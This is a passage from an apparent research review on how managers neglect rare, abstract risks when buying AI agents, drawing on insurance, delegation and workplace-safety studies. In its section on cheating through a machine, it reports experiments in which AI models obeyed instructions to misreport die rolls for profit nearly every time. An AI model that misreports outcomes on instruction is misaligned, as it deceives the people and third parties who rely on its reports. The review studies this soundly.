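In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) found that stating a small risk over a longer period can get people over the threshold. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. A disabling car injury happens about once in 100,000 trips, but a person who makes 40,000 trips over 50 years has a one-in-three chance of at least one. Subjects who considered the lifetime figure responded more favorably to seat belts.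 Since the risk itself hadn't changed, this supports the threshold explanation over the idea that people mind large losses less.

By the same arithmetic, the cheaper agent has a 14% chance of causing the $10 million claim over a five-year contract, compared with 5% for the better agent. Those figures may be harder to dismiss than the annual risks of 3% and 1%.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with real payments. People who saw the odds of a loss over a longer period protected themselves more, and they continued to do so when they made the choice repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. Lengthening the period has diminishing returns, however, because people also become less sensitive to the size of the odds.

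### Prospect theory and overweighted odds

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of choice under risk, implies that people give small probabilities too much weight. In the version that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a person faced with a possible loss of probability p acts as if its weight were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 3% chance a weight of about 8%. A manager who weighted chances this way would treat the gap between the two agents as about four percentage points instead of two. With a $10 million claim, the added loss would feel like about $410,000 instead of $200,000, and the manager would be too eager to buy the better agent.

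The probability-weighting model is least dependable for probabilities near zero, where agent disasters are likely to fall. *Rediscovering Risk* says of this part of the curve that "all bets are off". In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) conclude from the evidence that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. They show that the usual weighting functions omit this neglect and so predict that people will fully insure against any sufficiently unlikely loss, even at a bad price.

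Prospect theory predicts choices poorly even when the odds aren't extreme. Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019), in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and then had them make twelve insurance choices. The seventeen models they tested, including prospect theory, often predicted those choices worse than random guessing. Prospect theory therefore isn't a reliable guide to what a manager will pay for a better agent.

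Emotion may help explain who neglects a risk and who exaggerates it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that people who strongly fear an outcome focus on how bad it is and give too little thought to how unlikely it is. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, people who admitted that flying was very safe still refused to fly. An agent that causes a death could provoke such a reaction, but one that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong refunds probably won't. Similarly, people in studies by Slovic and colleagues judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases, which in fact killed about fifteen times as many.

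### Learning the odds from experience

Most of the subjects in the experiments so far read the odds, but a deployer usually learns them by running an agent and seeing what happens. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning the odds. They gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read a description of each gamble. The others pressed buttons to sample outcomes from both gambles, as often as they liked and for free, and then made one choice that counted.

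In one experiment, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the odds, but only 28% of those who sampled the outcomes instead. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. People act as if they give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

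Much of the gap comes from small samples. The students typically drew only about 15 outcomes, or seven or eight from each gamble. If a gamble had a 10% chance of losing 32 on each draw, the chance of seeing no loss in seven draws was 0.9⁷, or 48%.

For a 1% event, the chance that it is absent from 50 independent trials is

(1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If each trial has a 1% chance of failure, about 60% of people who run 50 trials will see no failures and may conclude that the risk is zero. Another 31% will see one and estimate the risk at 2%, and the remaining 9% will see two or more and estimate it at 4% or higher. These estimates are right on average, but most are too low and the rest are at least double the true risk. A tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. McClelland and colleagues' 50 rounds were too few for their subjects to learn much about a 1%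 risk, which may be one reason the split between low and high bidders persisted.

Small samples explain only part of how people treat rare losses. *Context-dependent outcome expectation contributes to experience-based risky choice* reports that people who sampled outcomes chose differently when they also had a hint about how many outcomes each option could produce. Someone who has seen only good results doesn't know whether a bad one is possible. A vendor can help by listing the kinds of serious failure its agent could cause, even if it can't estimate how often they would happen.

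Experienced professionals can make the same mistake. *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review written for the insurance industry by Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues, gives the example of an insurer that has paid £20 million for ten years of reinsurance without a loss and decides that the price is too high. If the disaster it covers has a 1% chance each year, the insurer should expect to go ten years without a loss about 90% of the time. One bad event can reverse such a judgment. The review reports that in two Californian counties, 34% of residents considered earthquake insurance unnecessary before the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989, and only 5% did afterwards.

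Successful protection makes it even harder to learn about a risk. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer et al., 2002) describes a simulation in which players spent money to protect property against earthquakes. When the protection worked, players saw little damage, concluded that earthquakes weren't very dangerous and spent too little. When it didn't, they blamed the damage on spending too little and bought more. Similarly, a firm whose reviewers catch an agent's mistakes may conclude that it no longer needs the reviewers.

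### Psychological distance

A loss can also seem unreal because it is distant. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman use the term "psychological distance" for distance in time, in space and between people, and for how hypothetical an event is. In their theory, people picture a nearby event in concrete detail but think of a distant one in general terms, giving more weight to the purpose of an action and less to its practical difficulties. A manager choosing an agent for next year may therefore think more about faster customer service than about what happens when the agent refunds the wrong person.

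Giving less weight to later losses can be reasonable. A firm that can earn 8% a year on its money should value a $10 million claim due in five years at about $6.8 million today. The cheaper agent's added expected loss is then $136,000 a year, still more than the $120,000 saving. Delay alone would therefore justify a little less care, but not buying the cheaper agent in the example.

A well-known example of social distance comes from charitable giving. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave an average of $2.83 after seeing the name and picture of one hungry girl in Mali (an identified victim), but $1.17 after reading statistics about millions of people in need (statistical victims). When a firm buys an AI agent, anyone the agent might later harm is a statistical victim, while the employee who argues for a lower budget is someone the manager knows.

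The evidence for these effects has weakened. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the studies of identified victims and found a very small average effect, a correlation of about 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated part of the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The broader theory has similar problems. In 2014, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić ran four large replications on whether distance changes moral judgments. Social distance had the predicted effect, distance in time had no consistent effect, and directly asking people to think more abstractly had the opposite effect from the one predicted. Maier and other colleagues later adjusted the published results for journals' preference for positive findings and concluded that the literature substantially overstates both the size of the effects and the evidence for them.

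A threshold of concern, below which people ignore a risk, and small samples, which often contain no rare failures, therefore explain the neglect of agent risks better than psychological distance does. Neither depends on how vividly a manager imagines the victims.

### From individuals to organizations

Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues believe most of the lessons about individuals carry over to firms and governments. Their examples include chemical companies that gave little thought to a disaster like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. They also cite a laboratory study of managerial decisions by Oswald Huber and colleagues, in which only 22% of subjects asked for the probabilities. These examples make the belief plausible, but they don't show how often organizations make the same mistake.

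Insurance experiments may understate how much people neglect rare losses. A policy in the laboratory removes the loss completely, whereas the better agent only cuts its chance from 3% to 1%, and people pay much more to remove a risk than to reduce it. Vasiljevic and colleagues describe a survey about a $10 insecticide that injured 15 users in 10,000. Consumers with children would pay an extra $2.38 for a product that injured five, and an extra $8.09 for one that injured nobody. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found a similar effect with a vaccine that cut the risk of disease from 20% to 10%. When it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57% of students said they would probably take it, compared with 40% when it was described as protecting half of the people who received it.

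Organizations also decide in groups, which can either correct or amplify their members' errors. If each of seven committee members independently has a 40% chance of treating a risk as zero, a majority will do so 29% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, a majority will do so 71% of the time. Members who have all read the same vendor presentation do not judge independently, so the committee may do no better than one person.

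Firms can also hire people whose job is to consider rare losses. In a 2011 experiment that Vasiljevic and colleagues describe, professional insurers set premiums using estimates from two actuaries. They charged more when the actuaries gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, than when both said 1%. A firm whose insurer or risk department has a say in buying agents may therefore treat rare losses quite differently from a student playing an urn game.

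An organization can also have a risk threshold that no individual in it has. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) shows that US regulators often write probability cutoffs into their procedures and use them in making decisions. A company could similarly ignore the risk from any agent with less than a 1% yearly chance of a serious claim. The rule saves attention, but it applies to each agent separately. A firm with 20 independent agents, each with a 0.9% chance, would accept all of them and face a 17% chance of at least one serious claim each year.

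## Experiments with managers who delegate to AI

Players in the insurance games protected points or small sums of their own money. In a few newer experiments, working managers made a decision about AI. None of the managers had to choose between a cheaper agent and a better one, but together the experiments show how managers react when someone points out a risk and how carefully they check work they have delegated.

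### Reminding managers of the law

In August 2019, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 managers at US businesses with at least 50 employees. All the managers first read that early users of AI were starting to profit from it. The control group then read that executives need to think about bias, safety, privacy and transparency. Each of the other four groups read about one of these instead:

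- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would make large firms assess their own AI systems
- the federal agency that regulates their industry
- a California privacy law
- existing law, under which a firm can already be liable for using AI negligently or for discriminating in hiring

The managers then said in how many business processes, from zero to ten or more, they would adopt AI over the next year. The average was 3.4. Reading about the bill lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%, and the reminder of existing law lowered it at least as much. The text about the industry's own regulator had no clear effect, and the text about the privacy law had a clear effect only after the researchers adjusted for differences between managers and firms.

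The reminder of existing law is the most revealing of the four because it did not change the managers' legal position. A manager who had already considered the cost of lawsuits had no reason to change plans after reading it. The control group also read about safety and bias, so the drop probably came from the mention of liability. Many managers seem to have given legal losses little weight until reminded of them, which is how people tend to treat an abstract risk.

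Lee and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the reminder left managers unsure how old laws apply to AI. Some respondents may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Respondents took about seven minutes on average, and their answers had no consequences for them.

The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), concentrates on what managers worried about. All four texts raised the importance that managers attached to safety, and none raised their concern about layoffs. The researchers' summary for Brookings, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, suggests that managers respond more readily to concrete harms they can measure, such as accidents, than to problems like bias. That would fit the idea that abstract risks get less attention, but safety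 and bias differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary how concrete either one seemed.

After being reminded of existing law, managers of large firms gave more importance to ethical issues and moved more of their AI budget into strategy. This fits Shavell's model, in which a firm with more assets has more to lose from a lawsuit, but large firms are also more likely to employ lawyers who would follow up such a reminder. Across the whole sample, managers took the extra money for strategy mainly from training and purchases from vendors. A manager worried about liability could also buy a better agent or check its work more closely, but the survey did not cover either.

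### Warning managers about job losses

Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, found a larger effect with a two-minute video. In November 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom, roughly 70% of whom expected their teams to use more AI over the coming year. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to watch a video about evidence that AI raises productivity, a video about evidence that it replaces workers, or a neutral video about AI companies.

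The job-loss video lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.44. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. It did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for it.

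Managers planned to adopt less AI after watching a video with evidence that it can replace workers. A firm that looked only at costs might have wanted more, since this is also evidence that AI can do the work. Nearly 40% of the drop in intended adoption came from a lower opinion of AI's benefits and another 30% from a higher estimate of its risks. The managers' hiring plans also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not simply protecting jobs. Merritt and colleagues suspect that the video left them more uncertain in general.

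Managers therefore do not ignore every risk, and they can be too cautious. In the worked example, if a video scared a manager away from the $0.25 agent, it would cost the firm $50,000 a year. It's hard to say whether the managers in Merritt and colleagues' study made this mistake, because a manager who dislikes laying people off is weighing a real harm. The researchers also measured intentions minutes after the video, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted or whether any firm bought less AI because of it.

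Better information about what AI can do may change delegation decisions less than one would expect. Buteau's blog post *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarizes an experiment with company founders. Compared with pessimistic information, optimistic information raised their estimates of AI's performance by about five percentage points and their willingness to let AI work alone by about four. But founders who gave AI the same rating still differed widely in how much they would delegate, so estimates of performance seem to explain only part of the decision.

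### Cheating through a machine

A manager can also know about a harm but feel less responsible because someone or something else carries it out. Economists studied this long before AI agents. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had students choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other students could see the stranger's payoff only if they clicked a button, which was free. Many didn't click, and fewer than half of those whose hidden payoffs matched the original ones chose the equal split. Dana and his colleagues called this room for excuses "moral wiggle room".

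Hiring someone else to decide has a similar effect. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber reported in 2010 that people shared less money with a stranger when they could pick another participant to decide for them, and that they tended to pick participants who shared little.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant earned 35 cents on average, and one who reported only sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report them.

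| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | about 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

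Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. A participant who writes "when I roll a one, report a six" has to state the lie, while one who turns a dial toward profit gets much the same result without stating it. The dial may exaggerate the effect, since probably only one of its seven settings counted as fully honest. But a second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages among those who did.

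Participants did not seek out the excuse, though. In the second experiment, about half of them delegated, whichever kind of machine was on offer. When 390 other people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether they were writing to a person or to an AI model. This result is probably the closest to deployers' situation, since they usually instruct agents in ordinary language. People asked for more cheating because they could request a result without naming the method, not because they were instructing a machine.

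When told to cheat as much as possible, three of the four AI models obeyed 98% of the time and the fourth 79% of the time. People given the same instructions were much more likely to refuse, even though refusing cost them money. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions reduced the models' cheating the most. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date.

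A manager who tells an agent to keep refund costs down is in much the same position as the participant with the dial. The manager doesn't have to decide to turn away a customer who deserves a refund, and may never learn that it happened. If it comes to light, the manager can blame the agent or the vendor behind it. An employee with the same target might have objected before the first wrongful refusal. Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-hailing algorithm, designed to maximize profit, that urged drivers to move away so that prices would surge.

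If this is what happens in firms, better information about failure rates won't help much, because the manager may already know them. Feeling less responsible also makes the problem of third-party loss worse. Managers who would feel bad about harming people might take care even if the victims will never sue, but an intermediary weakens that feeling. The comparison is limited because participants cheated on purpose to gain 25 cents, whereas a manager who buys the cheaper agent usually hopes that nobody will be harmed.

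### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied responsibility in checking an agent's work, the task that deployers most often give to people. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organizational or workflow charts. About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review five budgets or job descriptions that contained errors. The researchers used the answers of 813 managers.

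All the managers in a field got the same documents. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. The other two groups read that an employee who reported to them had written the documents. For one group this was ALEX-3, an AI employee, and for the other it was Alex, a human.

The researchers scored each review by precision (P), the share of flagged passages that really were errors, and recall (R), the share of all errors that the manager flagged. They combined the two into an F1 score:

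F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A manager who flags ten passages and finds seven of 14 errors has a precision of 70%, a recall of 50% and an F1 score of 0.58. Missing errors lowers the score, and so does flagging everything.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome, but it did matter at companies that already had agents on their org charts. There the F1 score was 0.44 for the tool and about 0.07 (16%) lower for the AI employee. The paper's estimates imply that these managers caught about 39% of the errors when the author was labelled a tool and 32% when it was labelled an AI employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers caught 18% fewer errors, a figure that probably comes from this drop in recall.

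Managers missed most errors under every label. At companies without agents on their organization charts, managers who thought they were checking a tool's work caught only about 42% of errors. The time limit probably lowered that figure, but busy managers have time limits too, so deployers probably can't count on human review to catch nearly all errors.

Managers could also ask for a second reviewer. When asking was free, 98% of the control group asked. In another version, asking earned them money if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost them money if they had caught most of them, and only 45% asked. At companies with agents on their org charts, the AI-employee label raised the share who asked from 50% to about 72%.

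Wiles sees this as managers passing the job on. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares the label to calling a spreadsheet Steve, which might lead its user to believe that Steve made the mistakes. One manager told the researchers about an agent named Kevin. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, colleagues discuss the agent's errors as Kevin's own. Managers also took less accountability for the documents with the AI-employee label. The share they assigned themselves fell by nine percentage points from 51%, and the AI system's share rose by eight points from 19%.

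The requests for help can also be seen as good judgment. Most of these managers had missed more than half of the errors, so they were usually right to ask, and by the paper's own measure their requests matched their actual performance better than before. The firm loses time but not much quality if the second reviewer is careful, whereas the errors reach the customer if that reviewer also assumes that checking is somebody else's job.

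The finding about org charts is less certain than the result for the whole sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI agents on their org charts, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. The researchers randomly assigned labels but not companies, and companies with agents on their charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern. The difference in the accountability shift between these companies and others is significant only at the 10% level.

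Even a modest fall in checking could change which agent is worth buying. In the worked example, reviewers caught two-thirds of the cheaper agent's errors that would have led to a claim. If they caught 18% fewer, the yearly chance of a claim would rise from 1% to about 1.36%. The cheaper agent's total cost, including review, would rise from $380,000 to $416,000, which is more than the $400,000 cost of the better agent. A firm that had budgeted for careful review would not notice the change until a claim arrived. The label also brings little benefit, since Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the same study, report that it did not meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt AI.

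The researchers recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work. This takes little effort, but it works only if that person knows that AI did the work. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) had managers at a consulting firm judge research briefs that junior analysts had written with or without ChatGPT. The managers found it hard to tell which briefs had been written with ChatGPT. When they were told, they undervalued the analysts' share of the work.

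### An experiment that would isolate abstractness

No experiment with managers appears to have varied how abstract an AI loss seems while holding its expected cost fixed. The reminder of existing law came closest, but it may also have changed how likely managers thought a lawsuit was. The job-loss video added new information. Wiles and colleagues kept the errors constant and varied who seemed responsible for them. The studies that restated a risk over a longer period did keep the risk fixed, but they concerned people protecting themselves and did not involve AI or organizations.

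A suitable experiment could use the choice from the worked example:

1. The researchers recruit managers who help choose their firms' software and give each one an account that stands for the firm's money. To keep the stakes real at a reasonable cost, they pay one manager in 20 whatever is left in the account, at $1 for every $100,000. A $10 million claim then costs $100, and the $120,000 saving is worth $1.20.
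2. Every manager learns each agent's chance of a claim and expected loss, as in the worked example. Half read these facts in a short technical summary. The other half read them in a story about one customer whom the agent misinforms, and see the expected loss as a line in the firm's budget. Both versions must give the same cause, size and date of the loss, or the story would add information as well as detail.
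3. For half of each group, a claim comes out of the manager's own account. For the other half, it comes out of a stranger's.
4. The managers choose between the agents at several different savings, and one of these choices, picked at random, counts. The largest saving a manager gives up to get the better agent is the premium that manager will pay for it.
5. Afterwards the managers state the chance of a claim with each agent and earn a bonus for accuracy, which shows whether the story inflated their estimates.

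Since the cheaper agent adds $200,000 of expected loss, managers who reason in different ways should pay different premiums:

| How the manager reasons | Own loss, summary | Own loss, story | Stranger's loss, summary | Stranger's loss, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every loss in full | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Counts only losses to the firm | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
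| Ignores rare losses until they seem concrete | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Some real managers dislike risk and would pay more than $200,000 to protect their own account, but random assignment spreads them evenly across the groups, so the differences between groups would still be informative.

Suppose the cheaper agent saves $120,000, and the story raises the share of managers who buy the better agent from 40% to 50%. The researchers would need nearly 400 managers in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, which is fewer in total than Merritt and colleagues recruited. They would need about twice as many to learn whether the story works better when it describes the firm's own losses than when it describes a stranger's. If the story also led managers to put the chance of a claim well above 3%, making risks concrete would be a poor remedy, because managers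 would go from neglecting the risk to overestimating it.

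## Company records and surveys of firms that use agents

The managers in those experiments had little or nothing at stake. Company records show what firms did when safety cost them real money. The best of these records come from airlines and factories and are older than AI agents, but the people in charge faced a similar choice between saving money that year and preventing accidents that might never happen.

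### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether accidents became more common after less profitable years. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the year before, because an accident itself reduces profit through repairs, claims and lost passengers. She also controlled for flight length, foreign routes, the airline's experience and anything that made a particular year safer for every airline.

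An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had about 7% fewer accidents the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. Good managers might both raise profits and keep planes safe, so Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average to rule out lasting differences in management. The estimated effect became larger and more precise.

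The estimated effect of profits on accidents also seemed to depend on airline size. It was two to three times the average among smaller airlines, while Rose found no clear effect among the largest. She suggests that federal inspectors may hold the largest airlines to a tighter standard, or that these airlines can more easily find money for safety. Accidents were too rare for her to be sure that the groups differed, but lower profits were also associated with more near misses and other incidents at small and medium-sized airlines from 1981 to 1986.

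Rose could not tell whether the less profitable airlines were short of cash, had little to lose in a bankruptcy or cared less about their reputation. Any of these would give a well-informed airline a reason to take less care, so misperceived risk is a less likely explanation, as it is for the firms that polluted more as bankruptcy approached.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

*Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment In Workplace Safety* (Filer and Golbe, 2003) examined the safety of factories in 13 large US industries from 1972 to 1987, using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Among firms with very thin margins, those with slightly better margins had safer plants, which fits Rose's result. But firms with more debt also had safer plants when margins were low, which is surprising because interest payments leave less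 money for safety.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 US workplaces owned by 2,251 companies, and followed the same workplaces over time where they could. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percentage points, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries had no relation to later debt, so they probably didn't cause the borrowing.

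Cohn and Wardlaw point out that Filer and Golbe had a small sample, compared different plants instead of following the same plants over time, and counted safety violations instead of injuries. A firm short of money can cut training or maintenance in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

Debt and injuries could still rise together for other reasons. Heavy machinery, for example, is both dangerous and good security for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for occasions when companies gained or lost cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

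- In 2004, a US law let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave companies with such profits a windfall.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, and companies whose debts happened to fall due had trouble replacing them.
- Between 2002 and 2008, the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel to more than $130. Oil producers then had more cash to spend at their other workplaces, which had nothing to do with oil.

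Each time, they matched the affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injuries changed. Injuries fell where companies gained cash and rose where they lost it. A change in cash flow of one standard deviation changed injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. Each comparison has weaknesses. The oil comparison covers only 19 affected companies, and the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the credit crisis. But the events affected different companies, so it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would explain all the results.

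Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each injury cost the company itself very roughly $99,000, and that a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1% fall in the company's value. If these figures are right, some companies that were short of cash cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. They didn't necessarily misjudge the risk, because a company that can't borrow may have to give up a good investment to pay this month's bills. However, Cohn and Wardlaw add that safety spending pays off slowly, that its benefits are hard to measure and that companies generally don't track it. The benefits of safety spending are therefore about as abstract as the risks of an AI agent, which makes that spending easy to cut.

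Lenders can also pressure companies to cut costs. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains a say in how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting cost-cutting makes workplaces more dangerous.

### Pressure to meet a forecast

Companies with enough cash may still fall short on profit in a particular quarter, and managers work hard to meet stock analysts' earnings forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, matched OSHA injury data from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 companies. They compared companies that met or barely beat the forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, because a company that narrowly meets its forecast may have strained to do so.

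Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or barely beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or barely beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. Caskey and Ozel linked the difference to heavier workloads and to cuts in spending, which can include maintenance and training.

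Injury rates were lower where injuries cost the company more. US states require employers to insure their workers against injury, and premiums range from $0.88 per $100 of payroll in North Dakota to $3.48 in California. Among companies that only just met their forecasts, those in states with high premiums had injury rates nearly 5% lower. Rates were also about 6% lower in heavily unionized industries.

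These differences suggest that managers were weighing a cost they knew about. But a premium also puts the loss in the budget, so it could equally have alerted managers who had overlooked the risk. Caskey and Ozel's comparison can't separate these two explanations, and states with high premiums may differ in other ways.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a similar pattern in aviation. The researcher, Madsen, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. They were 7% less likely for every 10% that profit was above or below the target. Rose had found that accidents fell as profits rose, but her model allowed only for a steady rise or fall, so it could not have detected a peak near the target. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously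 decides to cut safety to meet a profit target. If he is right, managers neglect safety because they are busy with something else, and a reminder might help.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety when more analysts join the earnings call. Questions about safety from people outside the company may offset some of the pressure that forecasts create.

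### What data breaches cost the firms that suffer them

A data breach resembles an agent failure more closely than a factory injury does, because most of the victims are customers who may never learn what happened. In 2016, Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation published a study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The typical incident cost the firm less than $200,000, which was about 0.4% of its yearly revenue and about as much as it spent on computer security in a year. Romanosky concluded that firms may have little financial reason to spend more on security.

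The study describes costs and does not isolate the effect of a breach on other outcomes. It covers incidents that became known and counts what firms paid, not what their customers lost. Low spending on security could therefore be a sound choice for a firm while leaving third parties with large losses.

A firm that judges by the typical breach can also underestimate its own losses. The median data breach in the study cost about $170,000, but the average was nearly $6 million because a few were enormous. Most managers who have been through a breach have been through one that cost far less than the average. For example, a firm might have a 10% chance of a breach each year and a security budget of $200,000. If its managers use the median, they will expect to lose $17,000 a year, and doubling the budget would waste money even if it prevented every breach. If they use the average, they will expect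 to lose about $600,000 a year, and doubling the budget would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a third of breaches.

### What managers say about risk

Some researchers have asked managers how they think about risk, which accident records don't show. In 1987, James March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives and an earlier questionnaire of about 500 managers in the United States and Canada. About 80% of the executives interviewed thought of risk only in terms of bad outcomes. They paid more attention to how much they could lose than to how likely the loss was, and few wanted to reduce a risk to a single number. March and Shapira concluded that managers tend to ignore very unlikely events, however serious, which is the same threshold of concern found in the insurance experiments.

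They also argued that a manager who is a little short of a target concentrates on reaching it and thinks less about what could go wrong. That would explain why accidents cluster near the target at the airlines Madsen studied and near the forecast at the companies Caskey and Ozel studied.

Other executives say they would knowingly sacrifice company value to meet a target. In 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal reported on a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with 20 more. 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. In the worked example, a manager who is $120,000 short of a target could buy the cheaper agent knowing that it costs the firm more on average. Better information about the agent would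 not change that choice, although a different target might.

Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem interviewed leaders of large American companies for a 2018 book on catastrophic risk. They describe companies that took disasters seriously only after one had struck them or a company like them. This matches the behavior of earthquake insurance buyers in California, but people who have been through a disaster may remember themselves as more careless than they were.

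Sensible managers can also neglect a risk because of what their colleagues do. Knowledge at Wharton describes a model by Kunreuther and the economist Geoffrey Heal in which one division's failure can bankrupt the whole firm. Each division gains less from protecting itself if the others don't protect themselves.

Suppose a firm has 21 divisions, each facing the choice in the worked example, and one $10 million claim against any division would close the firm. Every manager takes the firm's full loss into account.

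1. If the other 20 divisions buy the cheaper agent, there is a 46% chance that one of them will ruin the firm anyway. A better agent in the last division prevents only about $109,000 of expected loss, so it isn't worth the extra $120,000.
2. If the other 20 buy the better agent, the same purchase prevents about $164,000 of expected loss, so it is worth the money.
3. The firm as a whole would be about $300,000 a year better off if every division bought the better agent than if every division bought the cheaper one.

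Each manager can therefore be right to buy the cheaper agent, given what the others have bought, even though the firm ends up worse off. A company-wide rule would help here, whereas training managers to understand small probabilities would not. Kunreuther suggests that a central committee could set such a rule.

### The case that managers are too cautious

Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, argue that managers usually make the opposite mistake and pay too much to avoid losses their companies could easily absorb. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, for example, loses money half the time, but 100 such tosses lose money overall only about once in 2,300 attempts. A large company makes thousands of separate decisions, so good luck in some will mostly offset bad luck in others. They conclude that it should choose whatever is best on average and ignore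 the risk in each decision.

People often misjudge the overall odds of a set of small gambles. Rabin and Bazerman describe an experiment by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler in which students could accept a package of 150 small gambles. The chance of losing money overall was one in 300, but the students estimated it at one in four on average, and only 49% accepted. When the researchers showed them a picture of the possible results, 90% accepted.

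Rabin and Bazerman's test for insurance is easy to apply to AI agents. Extended warranties pay out only about 20 cents per dollar of premium, so they are a bad buy for anyone who can afford the repair. In the worked example, the better agent prevents $1.67 of expected loss for each extra dollar it costs, so it passes the test. If the cheaper agent costs only $0.25 a request, the better one prevents only 80 cents per extra dollar and fails.

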